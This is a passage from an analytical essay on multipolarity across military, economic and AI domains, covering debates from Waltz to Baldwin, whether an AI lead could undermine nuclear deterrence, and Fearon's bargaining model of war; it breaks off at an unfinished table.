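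The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, whom Krauthammer cites in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, argued that people could deny American unipolarity only by requiring the United States to achieve all its goals everywhere without help. This seems a fair criticism of Huntington, whose definition of a unipolar system requires that the superpower can settle important issues alone. If a pole is a state with an exceptional share of resources, as Ikenberry and colleagues define it, Huntington's own description of the United States makes the world of 1999 unipolar. Huntington's levels are ranks of states, so his theory does not address mismatches between domains.

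In *The Paradox of American Power* (2002), Nye explicitly separated the domains by comparing world politics to a chess game on three stacked boards. The top board is military and largely unipolar. The middle board is economic and multipolar, with the United States, Europe and Japan as the main players at the time and China rising. The bottom board covers things that cross borders outside government control, such as bank transfers, terrorism and computer hacking. Power there is so dispersed that Nye thought counting poles made no sense.

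A player on one board can affect the others, and Nye's main prediction is that a government that watches only the military board will lose. The United States could invade Iraq almost alone in 2003, but it needed other governments' cooperation to trace terrorists' money. The image is a good warning, but it does not specify how strongly the boards affect each other or when a move on one will decide the result on another.

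Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, offered a newer version in 2023. He describes a security order led by the United States, because only it can send large forces anywhere in the world, and an economic order with several leaders. A third, digital order is still forming, and technology companies hold much of the power in it. Governments try to use their strength in one order to gain influence in another. The United States uses national security policy to restrict trade in semiconductors, while China uses its commercial weight to win diplomatic support.

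Bremmer describes three possible futures for the digital order. If Washington and Beijing bring their companies under control, the order becomes bipolar and resembles a technological cold war. If companies keep selling to everyone, it stays global. If governments lose control of the companies, the companies become the leading powers. Five American companies owned most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which fits part of this account but does not show that they could defy the American government on a matter of security.

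Nye and Bremmer both treat military power as one level with a single leader, because they are thinking of the ability to fight far from home. Russia is a regional power at most on that measure, but it is level with the United States in nuclear arms. The weakness of dividing power into three levels this way is that it can hide a mismatch within one of them.

### Waltz's objection

Waltz rejected this approach in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), arguing that a state's economic, military and other capabilities cannot be weighed separately. No world government protects states, so each has to use all its capabilities together to look after itself. A state's rank therefore depends on how it scores on all of them. Ikenberry and colleagues later kept this requirement in their definition of a pole.

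Waltz was partly arguing against Kissinger, who as secretary of state had continued to say that military and economic strength no longer went together. Waltz replied that this view lets people notice a state's strengths and overlook its weaknesses, so they could call Japan a superpower for its economy or China one for its population. Waltz was right about Japan. Many people in the 1980s expected its wealth to make it a leading power, but it never became one.

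Other scholars still use Waltz's rule. Randall Schweller writes that a state in the top rank needs "a complete portfolio of power capabilities". The war in Ukraine also gives the rule some support. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have combined financial sanctions, intelligence and weapons deliveries against Russia, so a comparison of only the Russian and Ukrainian armies would have missed much of what Russia faced.

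Still, a state may not be able to use all its capabilities in every dispute. Waltz's claim is plausible for a long struggle between great powers, in which each side has time to mobilise, but much less so for a short crisis or a dispute over something that soldiers or factories cannot affect.

### Power over whom and about what

David Baldwin gave the most direct answer to Waltz, arguing in a 1979 article that a statement about power is incomplete unless it specifies who has power over whom, and on what matter. A capability valuable in one situation may be useless in another. For Baldwin, a single ranking of states therefore makes sense only if one issue dominates all others or power resources work almost equally well in every situation.

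In January 1968, for example, North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, and held its crew for eleven months. The United States was vastly stronger, but its few fighters on alert in South Korea were set up to carry nuclear bombs, and crews could not refit them in time to help. Washington then sent an aircraft carrier and called up about 13,000 reservists. Kissinger wondered whether calling up reserves against such a small opponent had shown resolve or overextension.

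Economists can add up very different goods because people exchange them for money at known prices. *Interdependence and power* (Baldwin 1980) gives the lack of anything like money in politics as the main reason for studying power in context. No exchange rate exists between warheads and export orders, so an index such as the Composite Index of National Capability has to use an invented one, which gives every indicator the same weight.

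Baldwin also explains economic power in terms of dependence. One country depends on another when ending their relationship would harm it. The size of the trade between them can be a poor guide to this, because a country may import a great deal that it could easily buy elsewhere and a small amount of something it cannot replace. Baldwin found this sense of "depend" in a seventeenth-century complaint about relying on foreign countries for hemp, which navies needed for rope. Advanced chips are a modern equivalent. The longer the buyer would take to find or build a substitute, the more power the supplier has.

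Most of the disagreement is therefore about fungibility, the ease with which power in one domain can be used to get results in another. Waltz accepted in 1986 that power is less fungible than money, but he thought it was far more fungible than Keohane did, at least for strong states. A strong state has many kinds of capability and can usually find one that works, while a weak state may have only one. This argument fits the United States and China better than Russia, which is very strong in one domain and much weaker in the others.

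In a 1996 article on American foreign policy, Robert Art argued that military force affects other issues in two ways. One is spillover, as when American protection made Western Europe and Japan secure enough to open their economies to each other. The other is deliberate linkage, when a government offers or withholds protection to get something else. Art accepted that wealth is more versatile than force, but thought scholars had badly underrated force by looking only at threats and wars.

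West Germany's monetary policy is a good example of linkage. In 1967 the head of its central bank promised in writing not to exchange the bank's dollars for American gold. He made the promise during talks about the cost of keeping American troops in Germany, when the Germans feared that the troops might leave. American military power thus helped the dollar for several years.

The same troops did much less for the dollar in France. France had its own nuclear weapons, left the military command of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1966, and converted large amounts of dollars into gold in the mid-1960s. It could do so partly because the American forces that protected West Germany also protected France. Washington could not easily withhold this protection, so it had little to bargain with. Force can carry over into economic disputes, as Art argues, but how far it does so depends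 on the other state and what that state needs, as Baldwin argues.

The two sides are closer than they sometimes appear. Keohane and Nye still considered force the dominant source of power, but thought using it had serious drawbacks because of the risk of nuclear escalation, resistance in occupied countries, damage to economic aims and opposition at home. They also argued that a state's resources produce results only through bargaining, where "a lot is often lost in the translation", as quoted in *Ordem Internacional e Hierarquia*. Keohane and Nye record that Art misinterpreted their position in a 1980 article and that he acknowledged this in print.

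### One overall count, several answers

Scholars who apply Waltz's rule do not broadly agree, which suggests that the rule does not work well. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in "The Myth of Multipolarity" (2023) that the world is still unipolar, though less completely than in the 1990s. They cite America's global military reach and its companies' lead in advanced technology, and they do not expect China to close the gap soon.

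Bekkevold (2023), in *No, the World Is Not Multipolar*, counts two poles, the United States and China. Together they account for half of the world's military spending, and their combined output is about as large as that of the next 33 economies. India's military budget is a quarter of China's. Russia has a huge nuclear stockpile, but Bekkevold thinks its small economy and limited military budget leave it with at most a supporting role beside China. Bekkevold also rejects blocs such as the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, because their members' interests differ too much for them to act as one pole.

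In the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper describe an "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China are clearly ahead but capable middle powers are gaining ground and will help shape events. They recommend flexible arrangements with many countries because they doubt that Washington can build a large coalition against China.

Other scholars count three great powers. Motin's *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024) cites several of them, including Graham Allison and John Mearsheimer, who list Russia alongside the United States and China.

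This disagreement is partly about how much power a state needs to count as a pole, but much of it comes from the choice of domain. The Stimson Center paper observes that people who see bipolarity tend to emphasise military power, while people who see multipolarity tend to emphasise economic, social and political factors. Someone who counts Russia as a pole is giving nuclear weapons a lot of weight. Each scholar's overall ranking is therefore partly a judgement about which domain matters most.

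A rule that the same paper describes makes this easy to see. Some studies call a system unipolar if one state has half of all power resources, bipolar if two states together have half, and multipolar if it takes three or more. Researchers designed the rule for a mixture of military, economic and other resources, but one can also apply it to the shares in each domain:

| Domain | Largest shares | States needed to reach half | Result |
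|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled warheads | Russia 45%, US 38% | 2 | Bipolar |
| GDP at market rates | US 25%, China 17% | More than 2 | Multipolar |
| AI computing power by location | US 72% | 1 | Unipolar |

The same rule gives one pole in one domain, two in another and several in the third. The economic result partly reflects the large number of small economies, and the AI result leaves out how close Chinese models are to American ones. Even so, anyone combining the three domains into one count has to decide how many warheads are worth a given amount of economic output or computing power, and the theories of Waltz and his successors do not provide a figure.

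The choice has practical consequences. Bekkevold warns that a company planning for a multipolar world may put its next factory in the wrong place, because two rival superpowers tend to divide the world economy between them. A government that talks as if several poles existed may also mislead its allies and rivals about whose side it is on. When President Macron spoke of Europe as a third superpower after visiting China in 2023, he annoyed Washington and appeared to please Beijing.

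### A test based on conversion

An invented example illustrates the disagreement between Waltz and Baldwin. Suppose state A has 10 units of nuclear power and 2 of economic power, while state B has 2 and 10. If neither kind of power is useful in the other domain, A leads by 8 in nuclear disputes and B leads by 8 in economic ones. If each unit is worth half a unit in the other domain, A has 10 + 1 = 11 in a nuclear dispute and B has 2 + 5 = 7, so A's lead shrinks to 4. If each unit is worth a full unit in both domains, both states have 12 in every dispute, and a single total for each state loses no information.

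Conversion can also work in only one direction. If B can turn wealth fully into nuclear power but A cannot turn nuclear power into wealth, A and B are equal at 12 each in nuclear disputes, while B still leads by 10 to 2 in economic ones. This is why many scholars prefer economic output as a measure of a state's potential. But the calculation assumes that B has already converted its wealth. Until it does, A keeps its nuclear lead, so a government deciding what to do this year has to consider the power that exists now.

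Separate counts therefore matter when conversion between domains is costly, blocked or slower than the dispute in question. According to the Stimson Center paper, the United States had only the nineteenth-largest military in the world in 1939 but the most powerful one five years later. America's economy was a good guide to its power in a six-year war, but would have been a poor one in a two-week crisis in 1939. Modern economies probably could not convert as quickly, according to the paper, because it is easier to turn a car factory into an aircraft factory than to turn a call centre into a weapons plant.

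Brooks and Wohlforth also rely on slow conversion to support their claim that China was not yet an equal of the United States. In a 2016 article, they argued that modern weapons are so complex that China would need a long time to turn its wealth into military power comparable to America's. Such a delay means that economic and military power can be distributed differently for decades, which is the main reason for counting them separately.

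A state may be able to convert one kind of power into another but lose too much by doing so. Japan has the money and technical skill to build nuclear weapons, but it would have to break or leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, overcome strong opposition at home and risk its alliance with the United States. For most purposes, it makes sense to count Japan as an economic power without a nuclear arsenal, even though these obstacles are largely political and a severe enough threat could remove them.

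A state cannot convert one kind of power into another when another state can prevent it or when no practical route exists. China has the money to buy many more advanced AI chips, but American export controls limit what it can get. Russia lacks a practical route from nuclear power to AI power, because its warheads cannot train a model and a threat to use them to obtain chips or engineers would not be believable. Such threats may still win Russia concessions on matters close to its survival.

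The answer can change over time and with the issue. China's separate position in AI computing would matter less if China learned to make enough advanced chips itself. A nuclear arsenal is almost irrelevant to a dispute over technical standards but could decide whether a government dares to attack a rival's data centres. AI is the least certain case, because a lead in it might convert into wealth and military strength much faster than leads in earlier technologies did, and no state has held a large lead long enough to show whether it will.

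## How an AI lead could change economic weight and nuclear deterrence

An AI lead could make one state much richer than its rivals, or make the rivals' nuclear weapons easier to find, intercept or disable. Growth usually takes years to change the ranking of economies. A breakthrough against nuclear forces could matter sooner, but it would have to work almost perfectly.

### Turning wealth into AI and AI into wealth

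China has the money to build frontier AI, and it generates more electricity than any other country. What it lacks is advanced chips.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The controls work because the supply chain depends on very few companies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. These limits partly explain why China's share of AI computing power is smaller than its share of world output, though American investors have also put far more money into AI.

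The smuggling estimates show that some chips get past the export controls, and the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. But Huawei is still so far behind Nvidia that China probably cannot reach parity before the end of the decade, however much it spends.

Conversion in the other direction, from AI to wealth, is harder to estimate. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. He assumed that companies could profitably hand only about 5 per cent of work tasks to AI in that time, which looks low now that AI does much of the work of writing software. At the other extreme, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years, growing about 26 per cent a year. This happens only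 if AI that can do the full range of human work needs a training run no more than 2,500 times larger than the biggest so far. Pruet and colleagues work for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in high estimates.

Neither estimate shows which countries would get the growth. If every country grew faster by the same amount, their shares of world output would not change. The table starts from the IMF's 2026 forecasts at market exchange rates and shows what would happen if American output grew faster than everyone else's for ten years.

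| American growth advantage per year | US share of world output after ten years | Chinese output as a share of American output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 66% |
| 1% | 27% | 60% |
| 3% | 31% | 49% |
| 10% | 47% | 26% |

If AI gave America a growth advantage of 3 per cent a year, China's output would fall to just below half of America's, making America the only economic pole by the half-share threshold. An advantage of 10 per cent would also reduce the effective number of poles from more than 9 to about 4. But China's inflation-adjusted output has grown faster than America's for decades, so AI would first have to reverse that difference.

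Cheap and open-weight models make a lasting advantage less likely. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Chinese companies have published many strong open-weight models. A bank in Brazil or a factory in India can use such a model without help from a frontier laboratory, and much of the economic gain then goes to whichever countries adopt AI well. The leader's advantage shrinks to a head start of some months and the ability to run more copies. The ability to run more copies could still be a large advantage, because other countries need chips to run the published models.

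According to Pruet and colleagues, a lot depends on how much computing power the most useful AI abilities require. If these abilities require far more than companies have used so far, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other countries could fall further behind. A country could also spend too much on the wrong kind of AI and become weaker than rivals that had invested elsewhere. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom they interviewed, thought that armed forces' ability to absorb AI would matter more than the technology itself. The same is probably true of whole economies. Factories at first used electricity just to replace their old central power source, and took a long time to find better ways to use it.

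### Finding mobile launchers

Wealth alone would not overcome a nuclear deterrent. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, but they have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. To overcome a rival's deterrent, an AI leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, block the order to fire them or shoot them down in flight.

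China and Russia carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks that can leave base in a crisis and hide. Satellites and other sensors collect more data than analysts can examine. AI can search that data quickly and combine images with intercepted radio signals, which could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to watch and bombard.

However, software can find a truck only if satellites have captured it in an image. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that ordinary cameras can see the land only about 30 per cent of the time because of darkness and cloud. Radar works at night and in any weather, but it used to be expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years, and could produce detailed images of a given area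 only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers much less ground, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 100 launchers are moving among 100,000 similar trucks, and a program labels 99 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 99 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, so only about one flagged vehicle in eleven is a real target. The defender can also make launchers harder to identify by disguising them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary truck from the outside.

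A US Air Force target-recognition program was right about 25 per cent of the time on images from an unfamiliar angle, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90 per cent, according to a 2021 news report that Fetter and Sankaran cite. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but a government still cannot train a program on decoys that its rival has never shown.

Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, so a launcher could drive away after the attacker had found it. The attacker could bombard everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or drive off them. At three dozen warheads per launcher, attacking 100 launchers would take 3,600, almost the entire American stockpile. Alternatively, the attacker could send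 new coordinates to missiles in flight, but the United States has avoided building this feature because an enemy might interfere with it or even divert the warhead.

MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that most studies assume mobile launchers are poorly operated, and that simple changes in routine could keep them safe today. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list other cheap measures, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving faster. Most of these would take far less time to adopt than a satellite network and a new generation of missiles would take to build. But launchers are most exposed before they leave base, so a rival that could spot preparations to disperse them might be tempted to strike first.

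### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly find submarines by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, apparently without either crew detecting the other. AI can help pick faint sounds out of background noise and combine them with other evidence, such as how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field.

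*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that AI will not improve submarine detection enough to threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. The paper examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, would improve detection, and only gradually. Ocean warming may offset some of that improvement, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that it is shortening the range of sonar in most of the areas studied.

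Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects much more from satellites. Some would use radar to look for submarines' surface wakes, and others would use lasers to detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Fetter and Sankaran's figures are strong evidence against the radar method. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect only if the operator already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves, and missile submarines generally patrol slowly.

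Underwater drones may be more promising, but most current ones have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without giving themselves away. Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that drones and other new sensors will help defenders more than attackers. Chinese and Russian missile submarines are easier to detect than American ones, so they stay fairly close to home, where aircraft, mines and other ships protect them. Their navies can install and repair sensors there much more easily than the US Navy can. The number of American attack submarines available to hunt them also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

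A less reassuring article, published in 2025 by City St George's, a London university, suggested that AI, drone ships and new sensors could make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission about China's underwater drones and its sensing programme, Transparent Oceans, but stressed that public information was limited and any conclusions tentative. Even if the United States leads in AI, its own submarines may become harder to hide.

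### Missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors for stopping long-range missiles, each with a success rate of about 55 per cent, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If misses are independent, firing four interceptors at a warhead gives a 96 per cent chance of hitting it. At four per warhead, the whole force could engage 11 warheads, while Russia has about 1,800 deployed.

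AI might help tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and design lighter interceptors. But the defender would need reliable data on enemy decoys to train it, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that a rival could falsify this data by behaving deceptively in its missile tests. Defending the whole country would also require far more interceptors. The most ambitious plan would put tens of thousands in orbit. The United States first considered a version of this, called Brilliant Pebbles, in the 1980s, and is pursuing space-based interceptors again in its Golden Dome programme.

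Rivals would see such a system being deployed and have years to respond. They could build more missiles and decoys, or use hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere at 40 to 50 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran say America's main interceptors cannot engage anything below 100 kilometres. They therefore think gliders strengthen deterrence, though many American officials have described them as a threat.

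A modest missile defence is much more useful after a successful first strike. If only five missiles survived, with one warhead each and no decoys, even today's 44 US interceptors might stop them. An attacker could therefore rely on a strike and a defence that are both imperfect. Countries with small arsenals have more reason to worry about this than Russia does.

### Disrupting command systems

A state may keep all its weapons and still fail to retaliate if its leaders cannot detect the attack or send an order. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including radars, satellites, aircraft and bunkers. AI makes it faster to find flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI could help an attacker confuse or delay warning systems. Cyberattacks require less new hardware than any other way of undermining deterrence, so a breakthrough could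 come quickly and stay secret.

Governments defend these networks heavily and run some of them on old or separate technology. An attacker would probably need to keep its access undetected for a long time, and could not test the attack on the real system without risking war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that cyber operations would mostly delay a response, which could still be valuable in combination with a strike. Some states have also planned for losing their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its command was wiped out.

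Defenders can use AI as well. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that American work on AI for nuclear command includes cybersecurity, although the Pentagon currently gives higher priority to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. NTI (2025) expects AI to improve confidence in attack warnings, but also to create new ways to attack the people responsible for nuclear security. Cheaper satellites should help defenders too. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with a network of 30,000, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth, so an enemy could no longer cut communications by destroying a few.

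Cyber operations are the hardest route to judge because a defender can often repair a flaw quickly after finding it, but may not find it before an attack.

### Designing and building weapons faster

Pimpale argues that the other obstacles are mostly matters of cost. Building enough satellites, drones and interceptors is physically possible but too expensive. On this forecast, AI could cut the cost of designing and producing military hardware to a tenth of what it is now by the mid-2030s.

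The evidence comes partly from the accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales, and AI could automate much of both. But even if both became free, the remaining 31 to 51 per cent would limit the fall in total costs to a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale responds that the price of parts includes a lot of skilled work. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain components worth a few thousand dollars. The example is a good one, but it does not show that the cost of whole missiles would fall as much.

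Pimpale also uses an invented example in which a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The defence loses because it has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence would win easily, but that would be a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would make the prices equal, and the defence would still lose if it had to fire several interceptors at each missile.

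The calculation assumes that the lagging state's costs stay the same. But open-weight models are only months behind the best, so its engineers would get some of the same help, and AI would make its missiles and decoys cheaper too. Faster design also does not remove the need for factories, materials and flight tests. This route is plausible if one state has far better AI and keeps it to itself for years, but much less so if the technology spreads.

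### When five expected survivors can mean none

An attacker considering any of these routes would want to know how many of the defender's weapons would survive. If the defender has 100 mobile launchers, each with a 5 per cent chance of surviving, the expected number of survivors is 100 × 0.05 = 5.

If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times:

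0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 missile launchers, and the outcomes are independent. The expected number of survivors is 5, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6 per cent, so the attacker should be almost certain that some will be left. Now suppose that all the launchers share one weakness, such as a radio signal that gives away their positions, so that the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of them and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The expected number of survivors is still 5, but the chance that none survives is now 95 per cent.

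Real forces probably fall between these extremes. If the launchers are split into ten groups, each with its own hiding places and communications, and each group survives or fails as a unit, the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| How the launchers' fates are linked | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| Ten independent groups of ten | 5 | 60% |
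| All found or missed together | 5 | 95% |

To be 95 per cent sure of destroying 100 launchers that survive or fail independently, an attacker would have to reduce each one's chance of survival to about 1 in 2,000. If the launchers would either all survive or all be destroyed, reducing that chance to 5 per cent would be enough. Whether AI threatens a nuclear force therefore depends on how closely the launchers' chances of survival are linked, as well as on the average success rate of the attacker's sensors.

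An attacker could learn something about the links from peacetime tracking, such as whether launchers tend to disappear from view together in bad weather. It could not observe what the defender would do in a war. The defender might jam radars, use decoys it had kept secret and send launchers down roads they had never used before. A single hidden countermeasure or flaw could determine whether the whole force survived, and the attacker could discover it only through a real attack, which it would get one chance to make. Even a leader who was sure of the all-or-nothing case would face a 1 in 20 chance that all 100 launchers survived to fire.

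Having different kinds of weapons helps the defender because they are less likely to share a weakness. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 of a defender's linked launchers, adding one submarine with an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving lowers the attacker's chance of destroying everything to 47.5 per cent.

A larger fleet also makes it more likely that some submarines survive, which puts states that rely on a few at a disadvantage. Asia Times reports, citing a Royal United Services Institute article, that Chinese writers have claimed a sensor network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. The institute's writers doubt it would be easy, because it would take several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines. If the claim were true, a fleet of ten would have a 60 per cent chance of losing every boat,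 even if each boat's survival were independent of the others'.

### Whether mutual vulnerability will last

People who expect deterrence to erode think that a large enough AI lead would solve several of these problems at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could find its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers or stop their missiles, and so dictate terms to them. Pimpale tries to explain how this could happen by forecasting falling costs. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold unless AI progress is extremely fast, because an attacker has to succeed against every part of a nuclear force at once, while the defender only has to keep a few weapons hidden. Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND goes further. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he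 calls AI a "fog of war machine" and expects it to make military deception more effective.

Both sides accept that AI will improve searching and targeting, and they differ mainly about whether the defender can adapt in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the defender usually needs less advanced technology than the attacker, and that it would see a rival filling the sea with sensors or space with interceptors. But it might not notice better software for analysing data that the rival already collects. This is the strongest reason to worry about a sudden lead, because the defender would not know it needed to respond.

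Analysts also disagree about how successful a first strike would have to be. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would be pointless, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American governments have long followed a policy of damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. On that view, a strike that left five missiles might give the attacker real bargaining power. The dispute depends on how much damage leaders would accept, so better technology cannot settle it.

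A government might decide against a first strike even if it thought it could win. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948 and could not have been confident of a quick victory. Pimpale thinks that accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, which might weaken moral objections. A president would still have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on a system that nobody had fully tested.

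For now, the case that deterrence will hold is stronger, especially for submarines, where Sanchez and Stefanick have studied the technology in detail. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of an AI race will not rule the world if deterrence holds, and that everyone will be in danger if it fails. Either way, an AI lead is much less attractive than *Superintelligence Strategy* implies.

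### How long the mismatch could last

Forecasts of how long nuclear forces will stay safe differ by a decade or more, largely because they assume different speeds of research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate, and the last of America's 12 planned new missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. Stefanick's forecast of 20 years of safety would be unreliable in that scenario.

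Such a speed-up has become easier to believe, though the scenario is not a forecast. In July 2026 leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). AI has also already made discoveries in mathematics and physics. But while a mathematical proof doesn't require a shipyard or test range, an attacker would still have to build and launch satellites, manufacture missiles and train crews. Meanwhile, the defender would be hiding its forces better. On current evidence, the mismatch between nuclear arms and AI will probably last at least until the mid-2030s.

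The mismatch could last much longer if the leader stays ahead in AI but never finds a way to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that AI may help its developers build better AI, which could make it practically impossible for other states to catch up while this continues. The paper proposes controls built into AI chips that might let a leader assure its rivals that it was not developing ways to undermine their deterrents. Pimpale doubts that a leader would agree to limits when only the other side would gain. The mismatch could also end if a lagging state catches up, with its own chips or with cheap models that need fewer of them.

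A long mismatch could still contain short periods of unusual danger. American forces were quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The United States never gained the ability to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force, but for a while its advantage at sea was greater than most people realised. A breakthrough in AI analysis could create a similar advantage in months, and the state losing its protection might be slow to notice.

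## How a mismatch can cause miscalculation

A government that has not noticed a change in the balance of power will keep bargaining as before, while a rival that has noticed will expect better terms. The two could then go to war even though neither wanted to. Whether a mismatch between domains makes this more likely depends on how governments estimate their chances of winning and how much harm a war would do them.

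### The bargaining range

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that a good explanation of war has to show why the two sides don't settle beforehand. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both would do better to agree in advance on whatever settlement the war would have produced.

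Fearon gives the example of two players who have to divide $100. If they cannot agree, they fight for the whole sum. Fighting costs each player $20, and each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. The settlements that both sides prefer to fighting are called the bargaining range. Here, they are the splits that give the first player between $30 and $70.

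More generally, let p be state A's chance of defeating state B, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the value of what they dispute. A will accept any share above p − a, and B will let A have any share below p + b. The shares acceptable to both span a range a + b wide, so a deal exists as long as war costs something. This result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling, can divide what they dispute, and agree on p. Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars, because states can usually add money or concessions on other matters to even out a deal.

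Different estimates of p are a more serious problem. If both players in the $100 example are certain they would win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no division of the $100 can give both of them that much.

### Disagreeing about which domain matters

Mismatched polarity allows two governments to disagree about who would win even if they agree on all the facts. The numbers in this illustration are invented. States A and B both claim a territory. A has 0.9 of their combined strength in AI and 0.5 of their combined strength in nuclear arms, and both governments know this. Each estimates A's chance of winning by taking a weighted average of the two figures. A gives the two domains equal weight:

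0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

B thinks AI matters much less in war and gives it a weight of only one eighth:

0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.55

Suppose each side's losses from a war would equal 5 per cent of the territory's value. A will accept no less than 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 of the territory, and B will concede no more than 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

The gap between the two estimates equals the difference in weights multiplied by the difference between A's strengths in the two domains:

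(0.5 − 0.125) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.15

A settlement is possible only if the two sides' costs add up to more than this gap, and here they total 0.10. If A had 0.7 of the combined strength in both domains, the second bracket would be zero and the choice of weights would make no difference. A mismatch is dangerous because it can lead two sides that disagree about what wins wars in general to disagree about who would win a particular war.

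Disagreement can also make peace easier. If A discounted AI and B gave it equal weight, A would accept 0.50 and B would concede up to 0.75. The range would be 0.25 wide, compared with 0.10 if they had agreed. The mismatch causes trouble only if each side gives more weight than its rival does to the domain where it is stronger. This seems fairly likely, since governments tend to invest in the weapons they believe in, and officials who have spent their careers on a programme rarely play it down. But a state that is behind in AI might fear it most.

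Fearon would not call the disagreement in this example fully rational. Two perfectly rational governments with the same information would reach the same estimate, and each would take the other's confidence as a sign that it had missed something. Fearon accepts that, in practice, analysts in different countries could judge the effects of a new technology differently because war is so complex. This is probably the main source of disagreement about AI. No two nuclear powers have yet fought a war in which one had a large lead in AI, so governments have no record they can use to work out the right weights.

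### Limited wars and contests of risk

The same disagreement has very different effects depending on what a war would cost.

| Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
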